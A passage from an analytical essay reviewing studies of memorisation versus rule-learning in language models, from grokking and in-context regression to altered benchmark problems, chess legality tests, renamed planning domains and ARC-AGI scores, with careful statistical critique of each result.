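and the matching one for the sine. This is a rule in the full sense. It gives the right answer for every pair of numbers once the network has the right angle for each number, and the network can learn the angle for 29 from any sum that contains 29.

Hu and colleagues applied their own test in this setting. They removed a square with a side of 16, about 8% of all the sums, from the 59-by-59 grid and trained five networks with settings taken from earlier work on grokking. Accuracy on these sums rose after the networks fitted the training data, but they still got some of the removed sums wrong. When the held-out sums were chosen at random, the same kind of network reached 100% accuracy on them, even though it trained on 80% of the grid instead of 92%.

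These results don't contradict Nanda's finding. A network with a complete set of angles would have filled the hole, so the five networks probably lacked a complete set. The test measured only accuracy, so it doesn't show whether they learned an imperfect version of the algorithm or a different method. The same kind of network on the same task learns a general rule when the training sums are scattered over the whole grid, but not when they leave a large gap. Whether a network learns a rule therefore depends on how the training data are arranged, as well as on the network and the amount of data.

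### How many tasks a model must see

The variety of the training data matters too. A language model can learn a task from a few examples in its prompt without any change to its weights, which is called in-context learning. It might do this by recognising a task from its training or by working out the new task from the examples. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, built a setting in which these two methods give different answers.

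Each task is a hidden list of eight weights, w. The prompt shows up to 16 examples, each pairing an input x with an output y, which is w · x plus random noise. The transformer has to predict each output from its input and the examples before it. It trains on a fixed collection of M tasks, w₁ to w_M, with new inputs every time.

The best method for those training tasks scores each stored task by how well it fits the examples in the prompt, then averages them:

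ŵ = Σ p_i w_i, with p_i proportional to exp(−(sum of squared errors of w_i) / 2σ²)

Here σ² is the variance of the noise. This is case-based reasoning in which each case is a whole task. The best method for new tasks is ridge regression, which ignores the stored tasks and solves for the weights from the examples:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

X holds the example inputs, y holds their outputs, and I is the identity matrix. The term σ²I pulls the weights slightly towards zero to allow for noise.

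Suppose each task has a single weight w, the stored tasks are w = 1 and w = 3, and the noise variance is 0.25. The prompt comes from a new task with w = 5 and shows the examples (1, 5) and (2, 10), so the correct answer for an input of 3 is 15. The stored task w = 3 fits the examples badly, but w = 1 fits far worse, so the first method relies almost entirely on w = 3 and predicts 9. Ridge regression estimates w as 25/5.25, about 4.76, and predicts 14.3.

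With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the stored-task method. It did as well as possible on the tasks it had trained on and badly on new ones. As the number of tasks grew, its predictions moved towards those of ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues then varied how much training it received on each task, and found a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks (about 16,000 and 33,000). Just below the threshold, more training moved the transformer closer to the stored-task method. Above it, more training moved it closer to ridge regression, even though the stored-task method would have achieved a lower training error.

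The stored-task method still did much worse than ridge regression at the threshold, so the result is hard to explain by saying that 33,000 stored tasks leave so few gaps that one is always close to a new task. That explanation fits even less well when tasks have more weights. Raising the number of weights from 8 to 32 only raised the threshold from about 2¹⁴ to 2¹⁶, whereas the number of tasks needed to fill the space grows exponentially with the number of weights.

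Stronger regularisation lowered the threshold but made predictions less accurate. Adding capacity to a small transformer raised the threshold. Barron and White found a similar pattern in their small networks, where the one with the least room to memorise solved the withheld sums. A network with more room to store tasks apparently needs to train on more of them before it stops relying on the stored ones.

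This is direct evidence against premise 4 for a transformer with varied enough training, but only on new tasks of a familiar kind. Every training task was linear, and the new tasks came from the same normal distribution as the stored ones. Raventós and colleagues note that nobody knows how to count the tasks in a large collection of ordinary text, so the threshold can't be applied to a commercial language model.

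### Memorising puzzles while learning to solve them

In *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) looked for a similar change in pretrained models, using knights-and-knaves puzzles. Knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver has to work out who is which. Suppose Ann says that Bob is a knave, and Bob says that both of them are knights. If Ann were a knave, her statement would be false, so Bob would be a knight. But then Bob's claim that both are knights would be false, and knights never lie. So Ann is a knight and Bob is a knave.

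They fine-tuned Llama3-8B and GPT-4o-mini on puzzles with two to eight people, usually 1,000 puzzles of each size. To measure memorisation, they made a small change to each puzzle, such as replacing one statement so that the solution changed, and computed

memorisation score = (puzzles solved − puzzles solved both before and after the change) / all puzzles

If a model solves 95 of 100 training puzzles but only 45 of those 95 after the change, the score is 0.50. Scores on the eight-person training puzzles were about that high, which suggests heavy memorisation.

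The same models also got better at puzzles they had never seen. Training on puzzles of one size generally improved accuracy on other sizes. In the most striking case, GPT-4o-mini trained on 10,000 eight-person puzzles that came with answers but no reasoning steps, and then solved 52% of new eight-person puzzles, up from almost none. Guessing cannot explain this, since eight people allow 256 possible answers.

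Memorisation and reasoning grew together during training. As Llama3-8B trained for longer, its memorisation score rose, but there was a fall in the share of solved training puzzles that it could no longer solve once they were changed. Both can happen because the score divides the number of lost solutions by all puzzles, while the share divides it by solved puzzles only. If a model first solves 40 of 100 puzzles and loses 30 of them after the change, its score is 0.30 and it has lost three quarters of its solutions. If it later solves 95 and loses 50, its score rises to 0.50, but it has lost only about half.

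When Xie and colleagues swapped the roles, so that knights lied and knaves told the truth, the models' accuracy fell to nearly zero. The prompt stated the new definitions, and the logic of the puzzle was the same. Xie and colleagues suggest that the models kept treating knights as truthful because the word has that association. If so, this failure has little to do with memorised puzzles, although it is counted as memorisation in the memorisation score, which was about 0.80 for Llama3-8B under this change. The models had learned something that carried over to different numbers of people and different statements, but not to a different meaning of the word "knight".

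### Is step-by-step reasoning a mirage?

A *chain of thought* is the intermediate steps a language model writes before its answer. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, argue that these steps mostly imitate patterns in the training data and stop working under even moderate shifts away from that data.

They trained transformers from scratch to apply two operations to strings of letters. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, so ABCD becomes NOPQ. The other moves the first letter to the end, so ABCD becomes BCDA. Each problem applies two operations in a row, and the model has to write the intermediate string as well as the answer.

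Every response was completely correct on combinations from the training data. When models were trained on three of the four possible combinations and tested on the fourth, moving letters twice, only 0.01% of responses were completely correct. The models had practised both operations, and their written reasoning on these problems was right every time, but their final answers were wrong.

The opposite happened when the training data contained only one order of the two operations and the test used the other. All the final answers were right, but all the written reasoning was wrong. The models had evidently carried out the operations in the order they knew, which gave the correct answer because the order does not affect the result (ABCD becomes OPQN either way). This is good evidence that they reused a stored procedure without regard to the instructions. Similarly, models trained on four-letter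 strings failed on strings of three or five letters, often by adding or dropping letters to get back to four.

Small models trained from scratch on a few artificial tasks may reveal little about large language models. The range of tasks may matter more than the size of the models. Training on only three combinations does little to push a model to learn each operation as a separate, reusable part, and in Raventós and colleagues' experiment, a transformer trained on a few dozen tasks also relied on the tasks it had stored. Large language models are trained on far more varied instructions.

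Zhao and colleagues partly answer this objection. They repeated the tests with two pretrained models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B, after fine-tuning them on the letter tasks, and report similar trends, so size alone is unlikely to explain the failures. But the pretrained models' answers on these tasks were random before fine-tuning, so their ability to do the tasks came from the same narrow data. The experiment shows that narrow training produces narrow skills even in a fairly large model, but not that such a model's reasoning in ordinary language is equally narrow. Zhao and colleagues list the artificial setting among their limitations.

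They also offer a theorem to support their view, but it is weaker than it may look. With probability at least 1 − δ,

test error ≤ training error + 2BΔ + B√(log(1/δ) / 2n)

Here B is the largest possible loss on one case, n is the number of training cases, and Δ is the total variation distance between the training and test distributions, meaning the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. The bound is an upper limit, so a large shift allows a large error but doesn't imply one. If no test case could have occurred in training, Δ is 1 and the bound is more than 2B, so it holds whether a model fails on every new case or gets them all right.

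### New maps and longer routes

Transformers can succeed when the training and test cases do not overlap. Tong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*, trained small transformers from scratch to find shortest routes on grid maps with some connections blocked. The prompt gives a start and a destination, and the model has to produce a list of moves (north, south, east or west) without intermediate reasoning.

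Training had two stages. The model first learned the layout of every map, including the test maps, from random walks. It then learned to find shortest routes on one map only. The test maps shared no places with that map and differed from it in size and in how many connections were blocked. On the test maps, the model found a shortest route more than 90% of the time when the route was no longer than those in training. It had never seen a shortest route on these maps, so on this task it was applying a learned rule rather than copying a stored answer.

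Variety again mattered more than repetition. With the same small number of training examples, the model solved 94% of the test routes when every example had a different start and destination, and 82% when the examples covered fewer pairs with 32 solutions each. Tong and colleagues found a similar effect when they fine-tuned the pretrained model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on school mathematics. In one category of problems, accuracy rose from 70% to 82% with about 1,000 questions chosen to cover many combinations of operations, but only to 72% with fewer questions and ten solutions each.

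The models did much worse on routes longer than those in training, even on the map where they had learned to find routes. One possible reason is that longer routes contain more hard stretches. To check this, Tong and colleagues cut each long route into two parts, both within the range of training lengths, and asked the models to solve each part separately.

| | Routes of 21–30 steps | Routes of 31–40 steps |
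|---|---|---|
| Model solves the whole route | 77.4% | 53.0% |
| Model solves both parts separately | 84.6% | 79.6% |
| Model solves the whole route, when it can solve both parts | 81.1% | 58.9% |

For the longer routes, the model could solve both parts 79.6% of the time, but it solved the whole route in only 58.9% of those cases. If it had always succeeded when it could solve both parts, its overall score would have been about 86% instead of 53%. Errors at a constant rate, like those in the long sums, cannot explain the difference. The model solved a single part 89.3% of the time, so at that rate it would have solved two in a row about 80% of the time. Something about producing a longer route made each part less reliable.

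Having the model produce ten routes at test time and keeping the shortest raised accuracy, but accuracy still fell steeply as routes got longer. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct routes instead of showing them, made training more stable but never beat the best model trained on examples. The failure may not be universal, since *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) reports partial generalisation to routes longer than those in training for models that read maps as images and were trained with reinforcement learning.

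The shortest-path model therefore has a rule that carries over from map to map, but not one that carries over reliably from short routes to long ones. Calling the model simply "case-based" or "rule-based" would be wrong about one of these changes. Similarly, pretrained Llama-2-7B could fill a gap in a grid of base-9 sums written in the usual digits but not in letters, and the puzzle solvers coped with extra people but not with lying knights. A test of premise 4 has to specify how the new cases differ, because success with one kind of change is poor evidence of success with another.

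A small amount of training data can supply the missing part of a rule. Tong and colleagues added routes of 32 and 34 steps to the training data, about 1% of the total, and accuracy on routes of 30 steps rose to nearly 90%. Routes of 22 and 24 steps helped little, even when they made up 12% of the data, and routes of 80 steps made the results worse. But the useful additions were slightly longer than the test routes, so the model no longer had to go beyond the lengths it had seen. The improvement at 30 steps therefore does not show that the model could handle any length.

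## Language models on altered versions of familiar problems

Companies that build large language models rarely publish their training data, so outside researchers cannot delete chosen cases and retrain a model, as Hu and colleagues did with a square of sums. They usually alter the test instead, by changing the names, numbers, wording or conventions of a familiar problem. If the new version needs the same method and is no harder, a large drop in accuracy is brittleness. It would suggest that the model used the wrong stored cases (premise 3) and had nothing else to fall back on (premise 4).

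But accuracy can drop for other reasons. Two short tests can give different scores by chance. The altered problems may involve harder arithmetic or have no solution, and a cap on the length of answers may cut off correct ones. People might do worse on the altered problems too. Critics have used each of these explanations to challenge at least one well-known result.

### Familiar methods with unfamiliar conventions

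Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, changed a convention in each of 11 tasks, so that the general method stayed the same but the answers differed. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 1.3 and PaLM-2, all now several generations old. The table shows some results for GPT-4, the strongest of the four, when it was told to think step by step.

| Task | Usual convention | Changed convention |
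|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 10: 98.2% | Base 9: 38.6% |
| Working out what a program returns | Lists count from 0: 73.5% | Lists count from 1: 24.8% |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Normal start: 87.8% | Knights and bishops swapped: 53.6% |
| Completing a set in the card game SET | Normal rules: 100% | One rule reversed: 61% |
| Judging whether a conclusion follows | Mostly true premises: 98.8% | False premises: 82.7% |

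GPT-4 answered most questions about the new conventions correctly. It named the next number in base 9 correctly 90% of the time and always correctly identified where the swapped chess pieces started. But its judgements about the altered openings were little better than guessing, which would be right 50% of the time.

Accuracy depended on how common a convention is as well as how much it differs from the usual one. Bases 9 and 11 are closest to base 10, but GPT-4 did better in bases 8 (60.2%) and 16 (74.0%), which programmers use, than in bases 9 (38.6%) and 11 (56.5%). This fits premise 2, because the training text probably contains more sums in bases 8 and 16, so a new sum in those bases has more stored cases near it.

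However, these scores understate how much of the general method GPT-4 had learned. When the prompt included 16 worked examples, its accuracy rose to 88.4% in base 9 and 99.9% in base 8. The examples did not change the model's weights, so it must already have had most of what it needed to add in these bases, but it often failed to use that ability when the prompt only named the base. Even with the examples, its accuracy in base 9 was about 11 points lower than in base 10.

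The alterations may also have made some tasks harder. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that sums in base 9 have more digits on average, and that people might do worse with unfamiliar conventions if they had limited time. They argue that people could still succeed with enough time to reason and revise, but they did not test any people. Most adults would probably make more mistakes in base 9 than in base 10, so the size of the drop alone does not show how brittle GPT-4 was.

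A dispute over language models' ability to solve analogies included the comparison with people that this study lacked. In 2023, Taylor Webb and colleagues reported that GPT-3 matched or beat students on several kinds of analogy, including problems with strings of letters. For example, if a b c d changes to a b c e, then i j k l should change to i j k m. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell altered the letter problems by shuffling the alphabet and stating the new order in the prompt. They gave the altered problems to people as well as to GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. People still did well, while the models' accuracy dropped sharply, so the changes did not simply make the problems harder for everyone.

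Webb and colleagues replied that the altered problems require counting positions in an unfamiliar list, which language models do badly. They found that when GPT-4 could write and run code, it solved the problems about as well as people did. This suggests that the models had trouble with counting rather than with analogies in general. But it doesn't show that the models without code were robust, since people could find the next letter in the list without writing a program.

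### School problems with new names and numbers

The best-known test of this kind is *GSM-Symbolic*, which alters problems from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and filled each one with new names and numbers 50 times, producing 50 versions of the same 100-question test. In another variant, they added a sentence that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. They tested 25 models, from small open ones to GPT-4o and OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview.

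| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers (average) | With an irrelevant sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | 87% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88% | 82.1% | 22.4% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93% | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues emphasise that a model's score varied from one altered version to the next. Gemma2-9B's best and worst scores were more than 12 points apart, although only names and numbers had changed. They take this variation as a sign that models match patterns instead of reasoning formally.

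Chance alone would produce variation of this size. If a model answers each of n questions correctly with probability p, its score has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p) / n)

A score of 90% on 100 questions has a standard error of 3 points, and the difference between two such scores has a standard error √2 times as large, or about 4 points. At Gemma2-9B's average of 79.1%, the standard error of a single score is 4.1 points, but the standard deviation of its 50 scores was only 3.0. With that standard deviation, the highest and lowest of 50 scores should be about 13 points apart. For each of the 25 models, the scores varied less than the standard error predicts. A student who knew the method but got one question in five wrong through slips would show as much variation, so this variation is not evidence that a model lacks the method.

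To test whether average accuracy dropped, Mirzadeh and colleagues compared the scores on the 50 altered test sets with the original score, which they treated as exact. On that assumption, Gemma2-9B's drop of 7.9 points is far too large to be chance. But the original score comes from only 100 questions, so it has a standard error of 3 to 4 points, and the drop is only about twice that. Desi Ivanova and colleagues objected in 2025 that the test should allow for error in both the original and the altered-set scores. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results would not be statistically significant under those assumptions, which they do not adopt.

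Most of the 25 models did worse on the altered problems, but these drops are not fully independent evidence, because every model answered the same 100 original problems. If those were slightly easier than the altered versions, that would raise every model's original score. Some of the figures also look wrong. Gemma-7B and its instruction-tuned version have exactly the same average and standard deviation on the altered problems, although they scored 53.8% and 29.3% on the full original test.

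Harder arithmetic could explain part of the drop. The altered problems have more three-digit answers and fewer one- or two-digit ones. Scores stayed much closer to the originals when only the names changed, which leaves the arithmetic the same. Mirzadeh and colleagues reply that Gemma2-9B and Phi-3-medium add and subtract almost perfectly with numbers of this size. However, a school problem often takes several operations, so a slight weakness with larger numbers could lower scores by a few points. Contamination could also have inflated the original scores.

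The stronger models' accuracy changed little, falling by 0.1 points for GPT-4o and rising by 1.5 for o1-mini. When Mirzadeh and colleagues also lengthened the problems by two clauses, accuracy fell to 44.8% for Phi-3.5-mini but did not fall for o1-preview, which scored 94.0%. Longer problems are harder, so even Phi-3.5-mini's large drop would not count as brittleness.

The irrelevant sentence had a much bigger effect. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Even o1-preview, which did best, scored 15 points lower than on the problems where only the names and numbers had changed, and GPT-4o scored 32 points lower. Neither sampling error nor harder arithmetic explains drops this large.

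The models may have learned that every number in a school problem matters, because in nearly all such problems it does. Pupils might make the same assumption, but Mirzadeh and colleagues did not test pupils. Some of their added sentences are also less clearly irrelevant than the one about the kiwis. One problem asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. Both o1 models left the donated items out of the comparison, as a person reasonably might.

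### How many sisters does Alice's brother have?

In *Alice in Wonderland*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2024) used an even simpler problem. If Alice has four sisters and one brother, her brother has five sisters, because Alice is one of them. The researchers wrote four versions with different small numbers and gave each version to the models many times.

The longer study that followed, *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026), reports average accuracies of 59% for GPT-4o, 51% for Claude 3 Opus and 48% for GPT-4. The other conventional models in the main comparison, including Llama, Mistral and Gemini models, stayed below 40%. Accuracy varied widely between versions of the problem. GPT-4 was almost always wrong when Alice had four sisters and one brother, and almost always right when she had four brothers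 and one sister.

Chance cannot explain the gap of nearly 100 points between the two versions. With 60 attempts per version, the standard error of each score is at most 6.5 points. Random slips are also an unlikely cause, because one wrong answer was usually the most common response to the versions that models failed. A majority vote over several attempts would therefore not have helped.

The researchers also checked whether the models had trouble with numbers or family relations by keeping the description of the family and changing the question. One question asked how many girls there were in total, which has the same answer and needs the same addition. Models that failed on the original puzzle did well on these questions, and most of the variation disappeared. The models evidently had difficulty reasoning from the brother's position, and this difficulty depended on details that should not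 matter. The numbers may not be the only such detail, since the versions also differ in whether they mention the brothers or the sisters first.

Nezhurina and colleagues did not test people, but claim that adults, and arguably children, can solve the puzzle easily. A human comparison matters less here than for base-9 addition, because the main evidence is the difference in models' results between versions of the puzzle. It is hard to see why a person would nearly always solve one version and nearly always fail the other.

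Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, solved all four versions almost every time. It also did well when Bob replaced Alice, but not on a second, similar puzzle that described both Alice and Bob. The researchers had published the first puzzle in May but had not published the second, and they suspect contamination. To test this, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on examples of the first puzzle. Its accuracy on that puzzle rose from near zero to high, but it still failed on the second. Contamination could therefore produce Claude's results, though the experiment doesn't establish that it did. The first puzzle had been public for only about a month before Claude's release, which leaves little time for it to enter the training data.

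Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, did better, but their scores still varied a lot between versions. These tests used less familiar puzzles, including one about male and female friends instead of siblings. DeepSeek-R1 solved 58.8% of the friends problems, although it scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, a difficult school mathematics competition. R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B, a smaller model trained on DeepSeek's reasoning, scored 72.6% on the competition but only 0.3% on the friends problems.

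OpenAI's o1-preview varied much less between versions. The results for o3-mini are unclear because the study's introduction lists it among the models with strong variation, but a figure caption describes its variation as weak. Both models averaged above 70% accuracy on three puzzles about friends, relatives and colleagues. Nezhurina and colleagues can't rule out contamination for either model because OpenAI does not publish its training data.

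The puzzles show that some very simple changes can cause large failures, but they don't show how often this happens. The researchers hand-wrote only a few closely related templates, and they call this lack of variety a key limitation.

### Long answers and impossible puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple gave reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, puzzles of increasing size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, which Marcus discussed. Another was River Crossing, in which pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat without breaking rules about who may be together. Every model's accuracy fell to zero beyond some size. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models do not develop general problem-solving methods.

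Within days, Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that two features of the test could cause a model that reasons well to fail. First, the test required a complete list of moves. The shortest Tower of Hanoi solution for n discs has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 15 discs need 32,767. At ten tokens per move (a token is a word or part of a word), that is more than 300,000 tokens, several times the limit of about 64,000. Second, River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people. The test included such cases and marked every answer to them wrong.

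Both objections are correct, but they don't explain all the failures. The models were already failing the Tower of Hanoi at about ten discs, which takes 1,023 moves, or about 10,000 tokens, well within the limit. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed River Crossing with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves, although it could solve the Tower of Hanoi with five discs, which takes 31.

Small errors may also explain the Tower of Hanoi results, since they add up over many moves as they do in long sums. A solver that makes each move correctly 99% of the time completes five discs in 73% of attempts, eight discs in 8% and ten discs almost never. The River Crossing results need a different explanation. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that examples with more than two pairs are rare on the web, but the puzzle also requires more search than the Tower of Hanoi, which has a simple repeating method.

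Nezhurina and colleagues criticise the study because larger puzzles are harder and need longer answers, so either the difficulty or the length might cause a failure. For the same reason, the collapse on large puzzles does not count as brittleness.

### Chess positions that no one has played

Another approach is to sort problems by how much memory could help. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) uses three sets of 500 chess positions. The familiar positions are from openings that each occur at least 1,000 times in a database of games between strong players. The intermediate positions come from playing ten random legal moves for each side from the normal starting position. The unfamiliar positions have both kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares.

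Each model received a position as a line of text and had to name the best move. Checking whether that move was legal is the most direct test of whether a model applies the rules, because the rules of chess are the same in every position. The table gives the share of illegal moves for three recent models. Gemini and Claude used their lowest reasoning settings. The GPT-5 figures are for moves written as a starting square and a target square, while the others are for moves in standard chess notation.

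| Model | Familiar openings | After random moves | Randomly placed pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 3.0% | 21.0% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 0% | 0% | 12.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |

Pleiss and colleagues see the illegal moves as their strongest evidence that the models do not apply the rules reliably in unfamiliar positions. They argue that checking whether a move is legal is no harder in those positions than in familiar ones.

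Their data cast doubt on this argument. The player to move was in check in 54% of the unfamiliar positions, where the pieces were placed randomly, but in only 0.4% of the familiar positions and 3.4% of the intermediate ones. A player in check has to make a move that ends it, so a move that would normally be legal may not be. Positions with check accounted for between 57% and 97% of the illegal moves in the unfamiliar set, depending on the model. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 made an illegal move in 21.9% of the unfamiliar positions with check but in only 0.9% of those without, or about two positions out of 230.

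Even in positions without check, every model made more illegal moves with randomly placed pieces than after random moves, so check does not explain the whole difference. GPT-4o's rate in these positions, for example, rose from 32.7% to 51.7%. GPT-5 with moderate reasoning made no illegal moves in the 17 intermediate positions with check, but failed on 21.9% of those in the unfamiliar set. At that failure rate, the chance of getting all 17 right would be under 2%, so check was probably harder for it to handle among randomly placed pieces. This could be due to unfamiliarity, but random placement can also create unusually complicated attacks on the king.

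An output limit of 1,024 tokens per answer affected Claude's results. Of its 500 responses to the unfamiliar positions, 200 reached the limit. In all 200, Claude had started to explain its reasoning before giving a move, contrary to the instructions. Excluding these responses lowers its rate of illegal moves from 72.0% to 54.3%. This is still far above the 2.2% for familiar positions, though the remaining responses are not a random sample.

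No one has tested people on the same positions. Pleiss and colleagues cite an experiment in which both novices and experts had error rates below 1% on a simpler chess task, even when letters replaced the usual symbols for pieces. But those players could see a board, while the models had to reconstruct it from a line of text. A fair comparison would give people the same text or give the models a clearer description.

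The quality of legal moves is even harder to interpret, because good moves may be more difficult to find in a chaotic position. Leela Chess Zero, a specialised chess program, played no illegal moves, but its average loss per move ranged from 3.9 hundredths of a pawn in one set of positions to 53.7 in another. Leela's results don't isolate the effect of difficulty either, because it learned from games against itself, and randomly placed pieces are probably unfamiliar to it too.

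Pleiss and colleagues suggest that step-by-step reasoning mainly amplifies memorisation, because each additional token brought a smaller relative improvement in unfamiliar positions. But in the positions where memory could help least, more reasoning reduced GPT-5's rate of illegal moves from 65.0% to 12.4%, which suggests otherwise. GPT-5 used about 17,000 tokens on each of these positions, compared with 3,400 on familiar ones, so it needed much more reasoning to apply the rules without a familiar pattern. It still usually made legal moves, which is evidence against premise 4.

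### Planning with renamed actions

In a planning problem, a solver must find a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. In Blocksworld, for example, it must rearrange stacks of blocks one block at a time. Starting in 2022, Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues used such problems to argue that language models cannot plan. One of their tests renames every action and relation but keeps the rules the same. The names don't affect a conventional planning program, so it does equally well on both versions.

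*Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) describes a renamed version of Blocksworld in which "pick up" becomes "attack" and "stack" becomes "overcome". A language model trained on planning, but not on this version, produced no valid plans for it. The model tended to use the original actions, even though the prompt defined different ones. This is a clear case of premises 3 and 4, because the model reused a familiar pattern that no longer fitted and did not adapt it to the new names.

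More recent models do much better. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) created 360 new problems in eight domains, some with solutions of more than 1,000 steps. They replaced all the names with random strings and used a program to check every plan. A revised version of the study includes Gemini 3.1 Pro, a model from 2026.

| Solver | Solved with original names | Solved with random names |
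|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a conventional planner | 234 | 234 |

GPT-5 lost 53 problems, or about 15 percentage points, which is four times the standard error for two independent sets of this size. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 14, or about 4 points, which is close to one standard error and could be chance. Comparing the results problem by problem could detect a smaller effect, since both sets contain the same problems under different names.

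Recognising the domains despite their new names does not explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro coped with the renaming. Its written reasoning shows that it consistently identified four domains, including Blocksworld, from their structure. Renaming reduced the number of problems it solved from 104 to 97 in those four domains and from 141 to 134 in the four it never identified, a loss of seven in each group. Where it did recognise a domain, its similarity measure evidently depended more on the problem's structure than on the names, contrary to premise 3.

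The model used considerably more tokens on the problems with random names and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536, which may explain some of the remaining failures. Random strings would probably slow people down as well, because they are hard to remember and tell apart. Corrêa and colleagues did not compare the models with people, and problems with hundreds of blocks would be impractical for such a comparison. Shorter problems could show whether renaming alone makes people less accurate.

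### Which drops survive the checks

GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus performed differently on different versions of the Alice puzzle, and DeepSeek-R1 showed similar differences on the puzzle about friends. These differences are too large to be chance. Difficulty doesn't explain them either, because the problems are short and solvable, and the changes give no plausible reason for people to find one version much harder. GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 without code also did worse on shuffled alphabets, and difficulty doesn't explain that drop because people did not do worse. Both results cover only models released by early 2025.

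Several other results do not hold up as evidence of brittleness:

- Chance can explain the variation between versions of the altered GSM8K problems, and GPT-4o and o1-mini showed no meaningful drop in average accuracy.
- The collapse on large Tower of Hanoi puzzles followed an increase in difficulty, and the largest River Crossing puzzles had no solution.
- Renaming the actions in planning problems no longer causes near-total failure, and the small drop for Gemini 3.1 Pro could be chance.
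- For GPT-5 with moderate reasoning, the illegal chess moves came almost entirely from positions with check, which were far more common in the unfamiliar set.

For the remaining drops, the main unknown is whether the altered problems are harder in themselves. Researchers have not tested people under the same conditions as the models on the school problems with irrelevant sentences, or on most of the tasks with changed conventions. The drops for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 on renamed planning problems are too large to be chance, but they also lack a human comparison. For the chess results, researchers still need to test Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning on unfamiliar positions that have the same number of checks and legal moves as the familiar ones.

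## Tasks designed to have no stored precedent

A model may fail an altered version of a familiar problem because it recalls the original. In 2019, François Chollet published a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI, that were meant to have no such original, so that a system could not solve them just by looking up past answers.

Each puzzle shows a few coloured input grids paired with their output grids, then one more input without its output. The solver has to work out the rule that turns inputs into outputs and draw the missing output cell by cell. In a made-up example, every input contains several shapes on a black background, and every output keeps only the largest one. Guessing is very unlikely to work, since even a 3-by-3 grid with ten possible colours per cell can be filled in a billion ways. The rules rely on ideas that people acquire early in life, such as objects, counting and symmetry,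 so a solver needs no language or factual knowledge.

The rule changes from puzzle to puzzle. A stored puzzle that looks almost the same as the new one might have a different rule, such as keeping the smallest shape, so copying its answer or its rule would fail. To succeed, a system must build a rule from two or three examples, which it cannot do if premise 4 is true.

Chollet's "memorize, fetch, apply" account implied that language models would do badly on these puzzles however much text they were trained on. Their scores stayed low for four years, rising from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to only 5% for GPT-4o in 2024, according to Chollet's figures (quoted in Willison, 2024).

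### Scores on three versions of the test

OpenAI's reasoning model o3 ended that period in December 2024. It scored 75.7% when ARC Prize tested it on unpublished puzzles, and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much computation. OpenAI had trained o3 on ARC Prize's public training puzzles.

The second version, ARC-AGI-2, came out in March 2025 with puzzles that often combine several rules. People can solve all of them without training, but o3 scored 3.0% that May. This o3 differed slightly from the earlier one because OpenAI had changed the model before releasing it in April.

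ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the grids with 135 small turn-based games. Nobody tells the player the controls, the rules or the goal, and each game has several levels that build on one another. The score depends on the levels completed and on how many actions the player uses compared with people. Claude Opus 4.7 cleared the first level of one game but scored only 2.04% on that game, so a model with a score near zero may still have completed some levels.

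| Date | Model | Version | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o3 (preview) | ARC-AGI-1 | 75.7% |
| May 2025 | o3 | ARC-AGI-2 | 3.0% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | ARC-AGI-2 | 92.5% |
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 | ARC-AGI-3 | 0.43% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | ARC-AGI-3 | 30.16% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7% |

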